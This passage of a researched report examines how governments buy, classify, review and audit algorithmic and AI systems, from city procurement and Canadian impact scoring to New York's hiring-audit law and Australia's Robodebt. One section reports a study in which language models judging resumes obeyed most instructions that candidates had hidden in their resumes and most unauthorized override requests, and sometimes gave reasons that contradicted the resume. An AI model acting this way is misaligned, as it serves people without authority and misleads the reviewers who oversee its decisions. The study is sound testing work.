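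Johnson and colleagues found that standard software reviews did not typically check whether a system worked, whether it measured what it was supposed to, or whether the city's cases differed from the training data. That last difference mattered in San Antonio, where algorithms trained on closed campuses in distant midwestern cities often failed in the field, according to Tech Policy Press' *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*.

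An omission like this can decide who wins a bid. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency scores two vendors from 1 to 15 on each of price, security, compatibility, staff and project plan. Vendor A gets 12 on each and vendor B gets 11, so A wins 60 to 55. But B has tested its model on claims from a similar agency and A has not. If the agency adds local evidence as a sixth criterion and gives A 2 points and B 13, B wins 68 to 62.

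A city's existing laws and habits also affect what it asks vendors. One employee in a city that cared strongly about privacy asked vendors where their training data came from and whether people had consented to its use. Employees in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke much more favorably about policing technology.

Asking vendors good questions helps only if someone can judge the answers. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for a model's R-squared, the share of variation in outcomes that the model accounts for, but did not know what value would be good enough. The guidance available to cities left them to set such thresholds themselves. A model with a satisfactory overall R-squared could still make large errors in one neighborhood.

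Vendors' paywalls kept buyers from trying the system before signing a contract. After the system had caused harm, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. By then the city had committed to paying, often without requiring the vendor to remedy the harm.

### Small purchases, gifts and copied contracts

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without a full purchase. They interviewed 19 people, so their conclusion is an informed impression rather than a count, but the routes they describe are easy to take.

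The simplest way for a city to buy a system without competing bids is to spend very little. Below a certain sum, which varies by city, employees can pay with a government purchasing card, and the city accepts the vendor's terms as they are. A procurement director explained that these cost thresholds let the city concentrate on its riskiest purchases, with price as the measure of risk. This makes sense for most goods, because a city that buys bad chairs loses roughly what it paid for them. But much of the loss from a bad scoring system falls on the people it scores, and the price doesn't reflect how many there are or what is at stake for them.

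According to slides by Johnson and colleagues, Los Angeles paid $50,000 for predictive policing software that later raised concerns about racial bias, and Detroit paid about $1.05 million for face recognition that led to wrongful arrests. With a threshold of $100,000, only Detroit's system would have required a full purchasing process.

Generative AI can cost far less. A $40-a-month writing assistant subscription for each of the benefits agency's twelve investigators would cost $5,760 a year. If they used it to summarize 4,000 claim files and 2 percent of the summaries left out a fact in the claimant's favor, the omissions would affect 80 households. In many cities, no committee would have reviewed the tool. Employees can start using free tools without even a purchasing card. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, and an IT leader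 worried that such tools could expose residents' information.

Gifts can bypass elected officials as well as purchasing staff. In 2018, as Tech Policy Press recounts, the public learned that the New Orleans police department had been using donated software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to decide where to send officers. The city council, whose formal authority covered contracts but not gifts, had never heard about the system. Civil rights groups could object only after the police were using it. One city in the interview study avoids this problem by centrally reviewing anything that involves a vendor, including donations.

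A government can also copy, or "piggyback" on, a contract that another government has negotiated. Some do this through a cooperative program, in which a lead state takes bids and negotiates terms that others can adopt. This saves work and can give the buyers more bargaining power, but it also spreads any weakness in the original terms. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, examined a dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. More than four in five came through a single cooperative program, NASPO ValuePoint. Officials in the lead state can therefore decide how much a vendor must disclose to dozens of governments that never negotiated with that vendor.

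Cities sometimes buy AI without realizing it. One city signed what it thought was an ordinary professional service contract to assign grades to its streets, which it would use to allocate construction money. It later discovered that the vendor's proprietary model assigned the grades. Vendors also add AI to software already under contract, and they don't always tell the city. An employee of a city with thousands of applications under contract said its standard terms did not require vendors to announce new AI features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others struggled to turn off AI features in office software that they needed to keep using.

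### What the contract leaves to the vendor

The legal scholars Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that systems bought from vendors effectively make policy, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). When the benefits agency buys its fraud score, for example, it also buys the vendor's choices about which past claims count as fraud and which errors are most important to avoid. If the agency wrote the same choices into a regulation, it would probably have to publish them and invite comments. When it buys them instead, the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis expected to pass to software designers leaves the agency altogether.

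Carvao, Adler and colleagues point out that an agency that changes AI vendors may also change what its system detects, gives little weight to or misses. A purchasing officer who picks a cheaper bid at a routine renewal might therefore change which families come under suspicion, even though no one proposed that change.

The vendor may also end up designing the human review. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that this happens when the tender documents leave the design open. They want buyers to specify when a person must confirm a decision, how staff can override or suspend the system, and who may do so. One of their example clauses requires that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Without such a log, the benefits agency could not calculate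 its override rate. They also recommend that future users try out realistic cases before the agency accepts the system, because staff under time pressure may be unable to use an override button even when there is one. Their proposals come from a review of earlier research and have not been tested in the field, so they don't show whether a buyer would get what it demanded.

A contract can restrict a system's purpose too. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which treats public purchasing as a moment of democratic authorization, recommends listing forbidden uses, such as using an evaluation tool for punishment without proper authorization. That would make some forms of drift a breach of contract. But if the debt-collection office wants the fraud scores, the agency and the vendor may both be willing to amend the contract, and the tenants are not a party to it. A city can at least consult residents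 before a vendor's interests are involved. In Seattle, the Community Technology Advisory Board helped shape the city's AI policy before any vendors were under contract, according to Planning Magazine.

Vendors often keep their choices secret. Often citing intellectual property, they refused to tell cities how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups, whether the training data contained copyrighted material, or whether they would train models on the city's data. Some vendors were more open. One that sold autonomous drones disclosed the conditions in which its technology was inaccurate, and the city changed its usage policy to avoid those conditions.

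For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states about six predictive algorithm programs. They concluded that most governments did not disclose enough to evaluate the algorithms' accuracy and fairness, according to *Algorithmic Transparency for Governments*, MIPLC's announcement of a talk by Brauneis. Kuehnert and colleagues, summarizing the same study, report that governments often lacked basic information themselves, such as what data the vendor had used for training and which inputs the system used to make decisions.

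Public records laws do not directly cover private vendors, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* notes. If a contract gives the agency no right to a validation report, a journalist or claimant who requests the report from the agency will get nothing. Purchasing staff who accept such a contract decide what the public can find out, probably without discussing it.

### Separate reviews of AI

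Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process. An employee who wants to use an AI system fills out a form or opens a ticket, and trained IT staff assess the risks. The review applies regardless of cost, so it covers free tools and small purchases that the usual process misses. Reviewers sort systems by risk to save time, and one said a low-risk request could be approved by the next day. Some cities required usage rules, public reporting or regular monitoring for high-risk systems.

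Tempe, Arizona, was among the first cities to require such a review. In June 2023, its council adopted a policy that requires one for every AI acquisition (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025, *Procuring Public-Sector AI*). When the city assessed a system for its public safety department, it invited its chief diversity officer to help identify risks and suggest restrictions.

A review changes little if the reviewers can only give advice. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, the council had adopted a policy requiring AI reviews. When a vendor told the city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she refused to buy the system. Reviewers in other cities could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. These reviewers may have known more about the systems than their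 colleagues did, but the departments that wanted the systems kept the formal authority to decide.

Some cities have tried to gain leverage by asking vendors the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, which San José launched in 2023, had more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies by June 2026, according to Kim and Kesari. Vendors fill out its AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, testing and performance. The coalition also offers a standard agreement that requires vendors to plan for and correct incidents and to let the government monitor and audit performance. Most cities in the interview study planned to adopt only parts of these documents. Neither document helps when an employee buys a system by card, and a city that copies another government's contract often does not reopen it to add terms.

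### Have the new rules changed practice?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the new rules have changed cities' questions more than vendors' answers. Kuehnert and colleagues analyzed 39 completed FactSheets. Vendors explained the purpose of their systems fairly well, and 16 received the top score for this. But 21 gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Twenty-two received the lowest score for describing their training data. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test, and another, when asked about performance, gave the time customers would save on writing reports.

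Interviews with ten public employees and nine people who worked for vendors help explain these gaps. The coalition makes completed FactSheets public and searchable, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements and fear that competitors will read them. Some vendors build on another company's model and do not know what data went into it. The coalition mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete and leaves individual governments to judge the answers.

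Even a vague answer can be useful if an official follows it up. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer could ask who the reviewers are, how long they spend on each case and how often they reject an output. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as a basis for approval, and recommend combining it with pilots, system tests or independent audits.

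AI contracts still contain little about AI's particular risks. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Seventy-seven percent were standard clauses, such as those on events beyond either party's control. Transparency provisions made up 5.3 percent and cybersecurity provisions 3.0 percent. Fairness and accountability provisions made up 2.4 percent, or about 90 provisions, which is fewer than one for every two contracts.

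These percentages are a rough guide, because one enforceable right to audit is worth more than several general promises. They also do not compare contracts from before and after the new templates appeared, so they cannot show whether terms are improving. Michigan's contracts for MiDAS and its replacement allow a limited comparison. After MiDAS had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, the state signed a ten-year contract for the new system at a projected cost of about $78 million. According to Kim and Kesari, neither contract had meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits.

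### The case for lighter purchasing

More demanding purchasing rules also have drawbacks. Tech Policy Press reports that many city employees find competitive bidding cumbersome and that San Antonio's purchasing practices favored large vendors. A small company with a good product may not be able to afford months of paperwork for a contract it might not win.

Small purchases can also let agencies test a system before committing to it. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. A short trial on a city's own records could reveal more than a vendor's FactSheet, and the city could end it easily. By contrast, state AI contracts in the dataset Kim and Kesari used lasted seven years on average. An agency that has spent a year choosing a system and then signed a seven-year contract has strong reasons to overlook a poor test result.

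The weakness of this argument is that a low price does not keep a trial small. For the same $2,000, the benefits agency could run fraud software on last year's closed claims, which would affect nobody, or on this year's open claims, which might delay a payment somebody needs for rent. Both trials fall on the same side of a cost threshold. The threshold also doesn't require anyone to end the trial, or to check whether investigators have begun to depend on the scores.

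San José's rules come closer to separating them, because its privacy office approves low-risk requests quickly and reserves the full assessment for high-risk systems. Kim and Kesari would also shorten contracts and make renewal depend on testing. Under both rules, the agency could start on the closed claims almost immediately, but it would need a full review before the software scored an open one.

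## Impact assessments, model validation and audits

The cities with AI reviews mostly wrote their own rules, while Canadian federal departments, US federal agencies and large US banks get theirs from a central authority. Canada's directive on automated decision-making is built around an impact assessment. The main text for US agencies is a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Bank regulators rely on model validation. They set out their approach in a 2011 guidance letter, SR 11-7, and replaced that letter in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

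| | Canada (2023 text) | US federal agencies | Large US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | The system makes or supports a decision about a client's rights or interests | The AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to services | The bank uses a quantitative model; review is stricter if more depends on it |
| Who signs | Nobody in particular at Levels I and II, the department's top official at III, the Treasury Board at IV | An agency official who accepts the risk | Left to the bank |
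| What evidence | A published questionnaire, bias testing and, above Level I, outside peer review | Testing, an impact assessment and comments from an internal reviewer | Validation of the model's design and results, usually before first use |
| What triggers a new review | A set schedule, or a change in what the system does or covers | A set schedule, or a significant modification, including a new purpose | Monitoring results; a bank should also consider more analysis when it extends a model's use |

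The three also differ in which software they cover. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency has no trained model, and its staff decide that a new bank account is worth 20 points, a recent move is worth 30, and any claim above 40 goes to an investigator. Canada's directive covers this points system because it applies to rules-based systems that assist an official's judgment. The other two exclude it, even though it can send as many households to an investigator as a trained model can. OMB's memorandum does not count software as AI if its behavior comes only from rules people wrote, and the bank guidance leaves out rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it.

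### One fraud score at three impact levels

Canada's questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 of these points, and questions about effects on people up to 52. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and appeals. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points, it can deduct 15 percent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level. Level I goes up to 25 percent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100.

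Suppose the benefits agency is a Canadian federal department and its fraud score receives 88 risk points. The point values for individual answers below are invented, but the scoring rules are real.

| How the agency describes the system | Final score | Share of 169 | Level | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions answered, 61 safeguard points | 88 | 52% | III | Top official |
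| The same answers, 62 safeguard points | 74.8 | 44% | II | No special approval |
| Two answers about the vendor's data unknown, 61 safeguard points | 84 | 49.7% | II | No special approval |
| Officers also use the score to end support permanently, and it draws on health records; 61 safeguard points | 132 | 78% | IV | Treasury Board |

The first two rows differ by only one safeguard point, but 61 is just under 80 percent of 77 and 62 is just over, so only the system with 62 gets the deduction. The agency might earn that point by documenting one more consultation. It would then no longer need its top official's approval, and under the 2023 text a person would no longer have to make the final decision, because that rule applies only at Levels III and IV. The deduction is meant to reward departments for protecting people, but here it removes a stronger protection than the one it rewards. One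 more point would also bring the system in the last row down to 66 percent and Level III, so it would not need approval from a committee of ministers.

The third row follows from the questionnaire's guidance, in which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that never found out what data its vendor used can therefore get a lower impact level than one that asked and got a worrying answer. Scoring unknown answers as the riskiest option would give the department a reason to press the vendor for information before signing a contract.

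Several other requirements limit a department's freedom to choose convenient answers. It must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built. It must publish the final results and may have to produce documents to support them. According to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at Levels II, III and IV must undergo peer review. An outside expert would therefore still review the fraud score at Level II, and the agency would have to publish at least a summary of the findings. But the expert only gives an opinion and does not decide whether the system launches.

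The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* concluded that the directive did not properly consider the justification for automating a decision, or evaluate whether a system would be used within set limits. The questionnaire now asks for the reasons for automation. Checking the limits is harder because a department completes the form before anyone uses the system. Even if the department updates its answers later, they may not show that investigators have stopped reading the files.

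### Testing, signatures and waivers in US agencies

OMB presumes AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions in any of many listed areas, such as detecting fraud in government services, deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits, and screening job applicants. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer.

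Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect its expected use. If a vendor won't share the code, model or data, the agency can query the system and study its outputs, or send the vendor test cases and receive the results. Querying the system directly gives better evidence, since the vendor can't choose what the agency sees. The agency then writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, along with a schedule for reassessment. An employee who took no part in developing the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments before signing.

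The memorandum directs agencies to let officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the program's results. It doesn't give the reviewer a veto. At the benefits agency, the official accepting the risk might be the head of the fraud unit. She understands the work better than a distant committee would, and she couldn't claim that somebody else had approved the system. But if her superiors judge her on how much fraud she finds, she has a reason to approve the system despite the reviewer's doubts.

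Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after determining in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons, as far as the law allows. These rules constrain the officer, but the officer's other duties include promoting AI across the agency, which may make it awkward to insist on a test that delays a system.

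The memorandum exempts pilots from the minimum requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out "when possible". Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check might have qualified. An agency could reasonably want to try a system before writing a long assessment of it, but the memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months, so two agencies could disagree widely about what still counts as a pilot.

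Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they met the requirements. If a high-impact system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it. Intelligence agencies are exempt from these requirements, and the memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

One requirement is human oversight "suitable" for the use, without any minimum staffing. An agency that is losing employees may find that hard to provide. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop untenable because of cuts. Such an agency could still produce an impact assessment that describes human review. To check whether the review happens, OMB would need to know how many cases each reviewer handles.

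### Bank models after SR 11-7

The 2011 bank guidance relied on the principle of "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator with no influence could write an excellent report that nobody acted on. The guidance therefore called for control staff to have the authority to restrict the use of models. It also called for a review of each model at least once a year.

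The 2026 guidance keeps effective challenge, including the need for those who challenge a model to have enough standing in the organization to make changes happen. Validators examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it as customers and markets change. For a credit model, they might check after two years whether about 5 percent of the borrowers it had given a 5 percent risk of default had defaulted.

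The regulators also gave banks more discretion. Validation "generally" occurs before first use, but an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation, with limits or closer monitoring. When a bank extends a model to a new purpose, sound practice involves "considering" further analysis. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

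A bank also decides for itself which of its models are material, based on their purpose and on how much of its business they affect. It may do little more than list and monitor the rest. This is sensible for protecting the bank, since the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. But a model that freezes the accounts of 2,000 poor customers may be immaterial to a bank with $50 billion in assets, even if some of those customers can't buy food that week. A bank filling out Canada's questionnaire would have to answer questions about the effects on the customers. In the US, other laws, such as those against discrimination in lending, require banks to consider these effects.

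The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. In November the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It covers what US law calls artificial intelligence, which an executive order had renamed "super intelligence" a few weeks earlier. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to it, and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

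The OCC's framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An examiner may ask a bank what its agents are permitted to do and who monitors them, but neither the framework nor the April guidance requires the bank to validate an agent before letting it move money.

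### Organizations that classify their own systems

All these controls depend on an early judgment about whether a system is risky enough to need them, and the organization that wants to use the system usually makes that judgment. This is practical, because a central office can't study thousands of systems and agency staff know what they use the software for. But the staff also have an incentive to decide that a system doesn't need the controls, since that saves them work.

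OMB's memorandum leaves agencies considerable room in classifying their systems. AI in one of the listed areas is high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for the decision. The benefits agency could argue that its investigators decide and that the fraud score is only one of the things they consider, which would be true on paper. But if the investigators confirm 98 percent of high scores after a few minutes with each file, the score largely determines the outcome in practice. The official who classifies the system may look only at the written procedure and miss this.

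The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside that category. The two positions can be consistent if a person evaluates each applicant and the AI only helps. But a tool that summarizes 500 applications can influence which ones a recruiter reads closely, so whether it only helps depends on what the recruiter does with the summaries.

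When an agency decides that a system in a listed area isn't high-impact, OMB requires the agency to document the decision and publish a summary of it. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision. Outsiders can use the summary to dispute the decision, but they have no summary to consult for a system that nobody reported.

Agencies also list their uses of AI in a public inventory every year. The 2024 inventory, compiled under the Biden administration's earlier memorandum, listed more than 1,700 uses when first published, and agencies classed 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. OMB gave agencies up to another year to meet the requirements for 206 of those 227, so the deadline had little immediate effect on most of the systems it was written for. A short delay may be better than a rushed test, but people remained subject to these systems in the meantime.

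In 2024 a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University listed 303 automated tools in Canada's federal government, while the government's own portal had 18 published impact assessments, according to the Canadian Press. The number of missing assessments can't be calculated from these figures, because many of the tools may not have supported decisions about clients, and the directive that requires assessments doesn't apply to some older systems. Someone would have to classify the 303 tools independently to find out how many assessments were missing.

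A 2023 California law required an inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems, meaning those that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The state's technology department relied on what agencies told it, and none of the nearly 200 that responded reported having such a system. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization, pointed out in 2025 that the state's prisons used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether people would reoffend. It also noted that the unemployment agency had used fraud-scoring software during the pandemic and suspended 1.1 million claims, about 600,000 of which were later confirmed as legitimate.

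The definition includes systems that only "assist" human discretion, so it seems to cover a tool that predicts reoffending, even if a prison official could argue that the score only informs a counselor. The unemployment agency could say that it no longer used the software. An inventory that lists no high-risk systems is probably better evidence of how agencies read the definition than of what software they use.

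### The audit of nine Dutch algorithms

An auditor can check an organization's account of its own system. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, did this in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose algorithms that affected citizens or businesses, from simple decision rules to more complex models, across several areas of government, and tested each against a framework it had published the year before. The framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security and management, and includes ethical questions in each of these areas.

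Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over how the algorithm performed, bias, data leaks and unauthorized access. The police had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where and when crime was likely. Other organizations had outsourced an algorithm without clear agreements about who was responsible for what.

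The audit is strong evidence that organizations were using algorithms without basic controls and had not corrected this themselves. It doesn't show that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail, because the Court selected the nine it audited. A failure also doesn't mean that an algorithm made bad decisions. An algorithm could fail because the agency doesn't control who can log in and change its settings, even if nobody has tampered with them.

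A framework for auditing an algorithm would probably not reveal the editing by intelligence officers that Waardenburg and colleagues observed, because it happened when staff prepared advice from the algorithm's output. To detect it, an auditor would have had to compare the predictions with the slides that police managers saw.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court asked 70 government organizations about their AI and counted 433 systems, including experimental ones. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only 5 percent appeared in the public algorithm register. The survey was less detailed than the 2022 audit, which showed what problems a close outside examination can find, but it suggests that most systems had not had even a basic internal examination. The Court can report its findings to parliament but can't order a ministry to stop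 using a system.

### New York City's hiring law

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The central measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

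impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the selection rates are 25 and 20 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors calculate this ratio for sex categories, race and ethnicity categories, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though the employer might still lose a discrimination lawsuit. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool selects good employees.

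For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required disclosures, searching as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs did not count, because the city's rules cover only tools whose output replaces human judgment or carries more weight than any other factor. An employer who considers a score alongside a recruiter's opinion can say that the two have equal weight. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer that doesn't need an audit from one that needs an audit and hasn't had one.

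People who worked under the law described similar difficulties. Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that unclear definitions left auditors, vendors and employers to work out what the law required. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed. A vendor may hold the scores while each employer holds the applicant data, and neither has much incentive to share what it holds.

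The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller (2025) found that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 information line, and operators failed to direct three-quarters of them to the right place. Candidates also can't easily complain about a tool if the employer never disclosed it.

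The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They called these cases potential because they faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But because both reviews applied the same law to the same companies, the difference probably reflects how thoroughly each reviewer looked. Anyone relying on official compliance figures from before the Comptroller's audit would have thought the law far more effective than it was.

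### Testing whether a hiring system is ready

A bias audit would miss some faults that matter when an organization delegates part of its hiring to a language model. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) proposes a broader audit of whether such a system is ready for use. The audit tests the whole setup, including the instructions, the output format and the rules on who may make exceptions, because the same model can behave differently in two companies.

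Researchers built 210 resumes for 14 jobs, with known differences in qualifications, and had 15 experts check that the stronger versions were stronger. Four language models then judged the resumes in six ways, including accepting or rejecting a candidate, giving a score, and choosing between two candidates. Scores generally distinguished better from worse qualifications more reliably than accept-or-reject decisions. When the models compared two resumes, their order significantly affected which one was chosen. Changing the names to suggest a different race, ethnicity or caste had little or no effect. A company that tested only for bias by name might therefore approve a system whose choices depend partly on the order in which resumes are presented.

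The second part of the audit tested whether the models followed instructions from people who lacked the authority to give them. In a typical company, a recruiter can assess a candidate, but only an administrator can waive a required qualification. Without clear controls, the models complied with about 65 percent of unauthorized requests from insiders to override a decision and about 96 percent of the instructions that candidates had hidden in their resumes. When Roy and colleagues labeled each user's permissions and separated the resume text from the instructions, these rates fell to 1 percent and below 6 percent, respectively. If 200 applicants hid such instructions, a rate of 5 percent would still mean that the models followed ten of them.

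The stated reasons for a decision could also contradict the qualifications in the resume, sometimes even when the decision had not changed. This is a problem for any control that relies on explanations, because a reviewer who accepts a plausible reason without checking it may be approving a decision made on some other basis.

The resumes were artificial and nobody was hired, so the audit can't show whether the highest-scoring candidates would have done the job well. It gives an approver specific failures to test for before launch and again after the vendor changes the model. An organization could run a smaller version of the audit on its own job descriptions in a few days.

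### When a reviewer can refuse

Most of these reviewers can comment, publish or report, but the people who want the system decide whether to deploy it. One reason to give an independent body the power to refuse is that developers must then produce evidence that would satisfy someone with nothing to gain from the launch. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt made this case in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He proposed a regulator that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their developers had shown them to be safe and effective, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs.

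The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied offer some support for the argument. An IT director who had the power to refuse a secretive vendor did so, while many purchases went ahead where reviewers could only advise. The comparison covers only a few cities, and those willing to give reviewers a veto may also have been more careful in other ways. No one has yet compared large numbers of similar systems with and without an independent veto.

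A veto also has drawbacks, such as the self-censorship that Schmitz and colleagues found in German agencies. A slow reviewer can delay a system that would have made fewer mistakes than the staff it assists. A decision at launch does little about human review that weakens two years later, unless the body can reopen the case and suspend the system.

The power to refuse also does little if the applicant decides which systems the body reviews. Suppose an agency has 40 systems that deserve a full review, and an independent panel would find serious faults in a quarter of them. If the agency submits all 40, the panel stops ten. If the agency classifies only 12 as high-risk, and a quarter of those are faulty, the panel stops three. The other seven faulty systems go into use, and the agency has broken no rule that is easy to enforce. Canada's Treasury Board has this problem at Level IV. It is independent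 of the departments, but it sees only the systems that the departments' own answers place at that level.

The panel would do better if it could choose systems itself. It could look for them in contracts and payment records, or ask front-line staff what software they use, and then classify a random sample without relying on the agency's answers. This would take far less work than reviewing every system, and an official who leaves a system off the list might be caught.

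## Inquiries and court cases on who really decided

Australia's Robodebt scheme went through a legal check, a costing and a Cabinet committee before it started, but it was still unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019, it used tax records to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much in benefits. Two public bodies with the power to compel testimony and documents later investigated it, so the evidence of who approved what is unusually full. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the whole scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the conduct of six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

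### How income averaging created debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. The tax office usually has only each employer's total for a longer period, often a year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then receives benefits and earns nothing in the other 13. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. Robodebt averages the $26,000 on her tax record to $1,000 a fortnight, so it counts $13,000 as undeclared income from the fortnights when she was on benefits. If each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents (an invented rule), it calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of those fortnights, or $5,850 in all. It could also add a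 10 percent penalty, bringing the bill to $6,435, even though she owes nothing.

The average would be right for a colleague who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but his tax record would be the same, so the annual figure can't be used to tell the two apart. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

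Officials had used averaging for more than 30 years as a last resort, after an experienced investigator had contacted the person and the employers and still could not find the fortnightly figures. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year in this way, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default whenever someone did not respond or could not disprove the figure. By late 2016 the system was sending 20,000 notices a week. Some went to old addresses, and the compliance team's telephone number was deliberately left out of the letters so that people would respond online. Averaging now had a far greater role than ever before, but because the method was old, ministers could insist that nothing had changed.

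### The path to Cabinet approval

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and looked for overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Compliance staff at Human Services developed the idea during 2014 and presented it to Social Services in October. Two Social Services officers later testified that they had found it laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but neither said so at the time.

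On November 7, 2014, a policy adviser at Social Services wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that the department could not let debts based on it reach a tribunal. On December 18, one of the department's lawyers confirmed the problem in a single, more cautious sentence, saying that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed on its advice at the time. But on January 20, 2015, Social Services sent Human Services written comments that included its lawyers' view.

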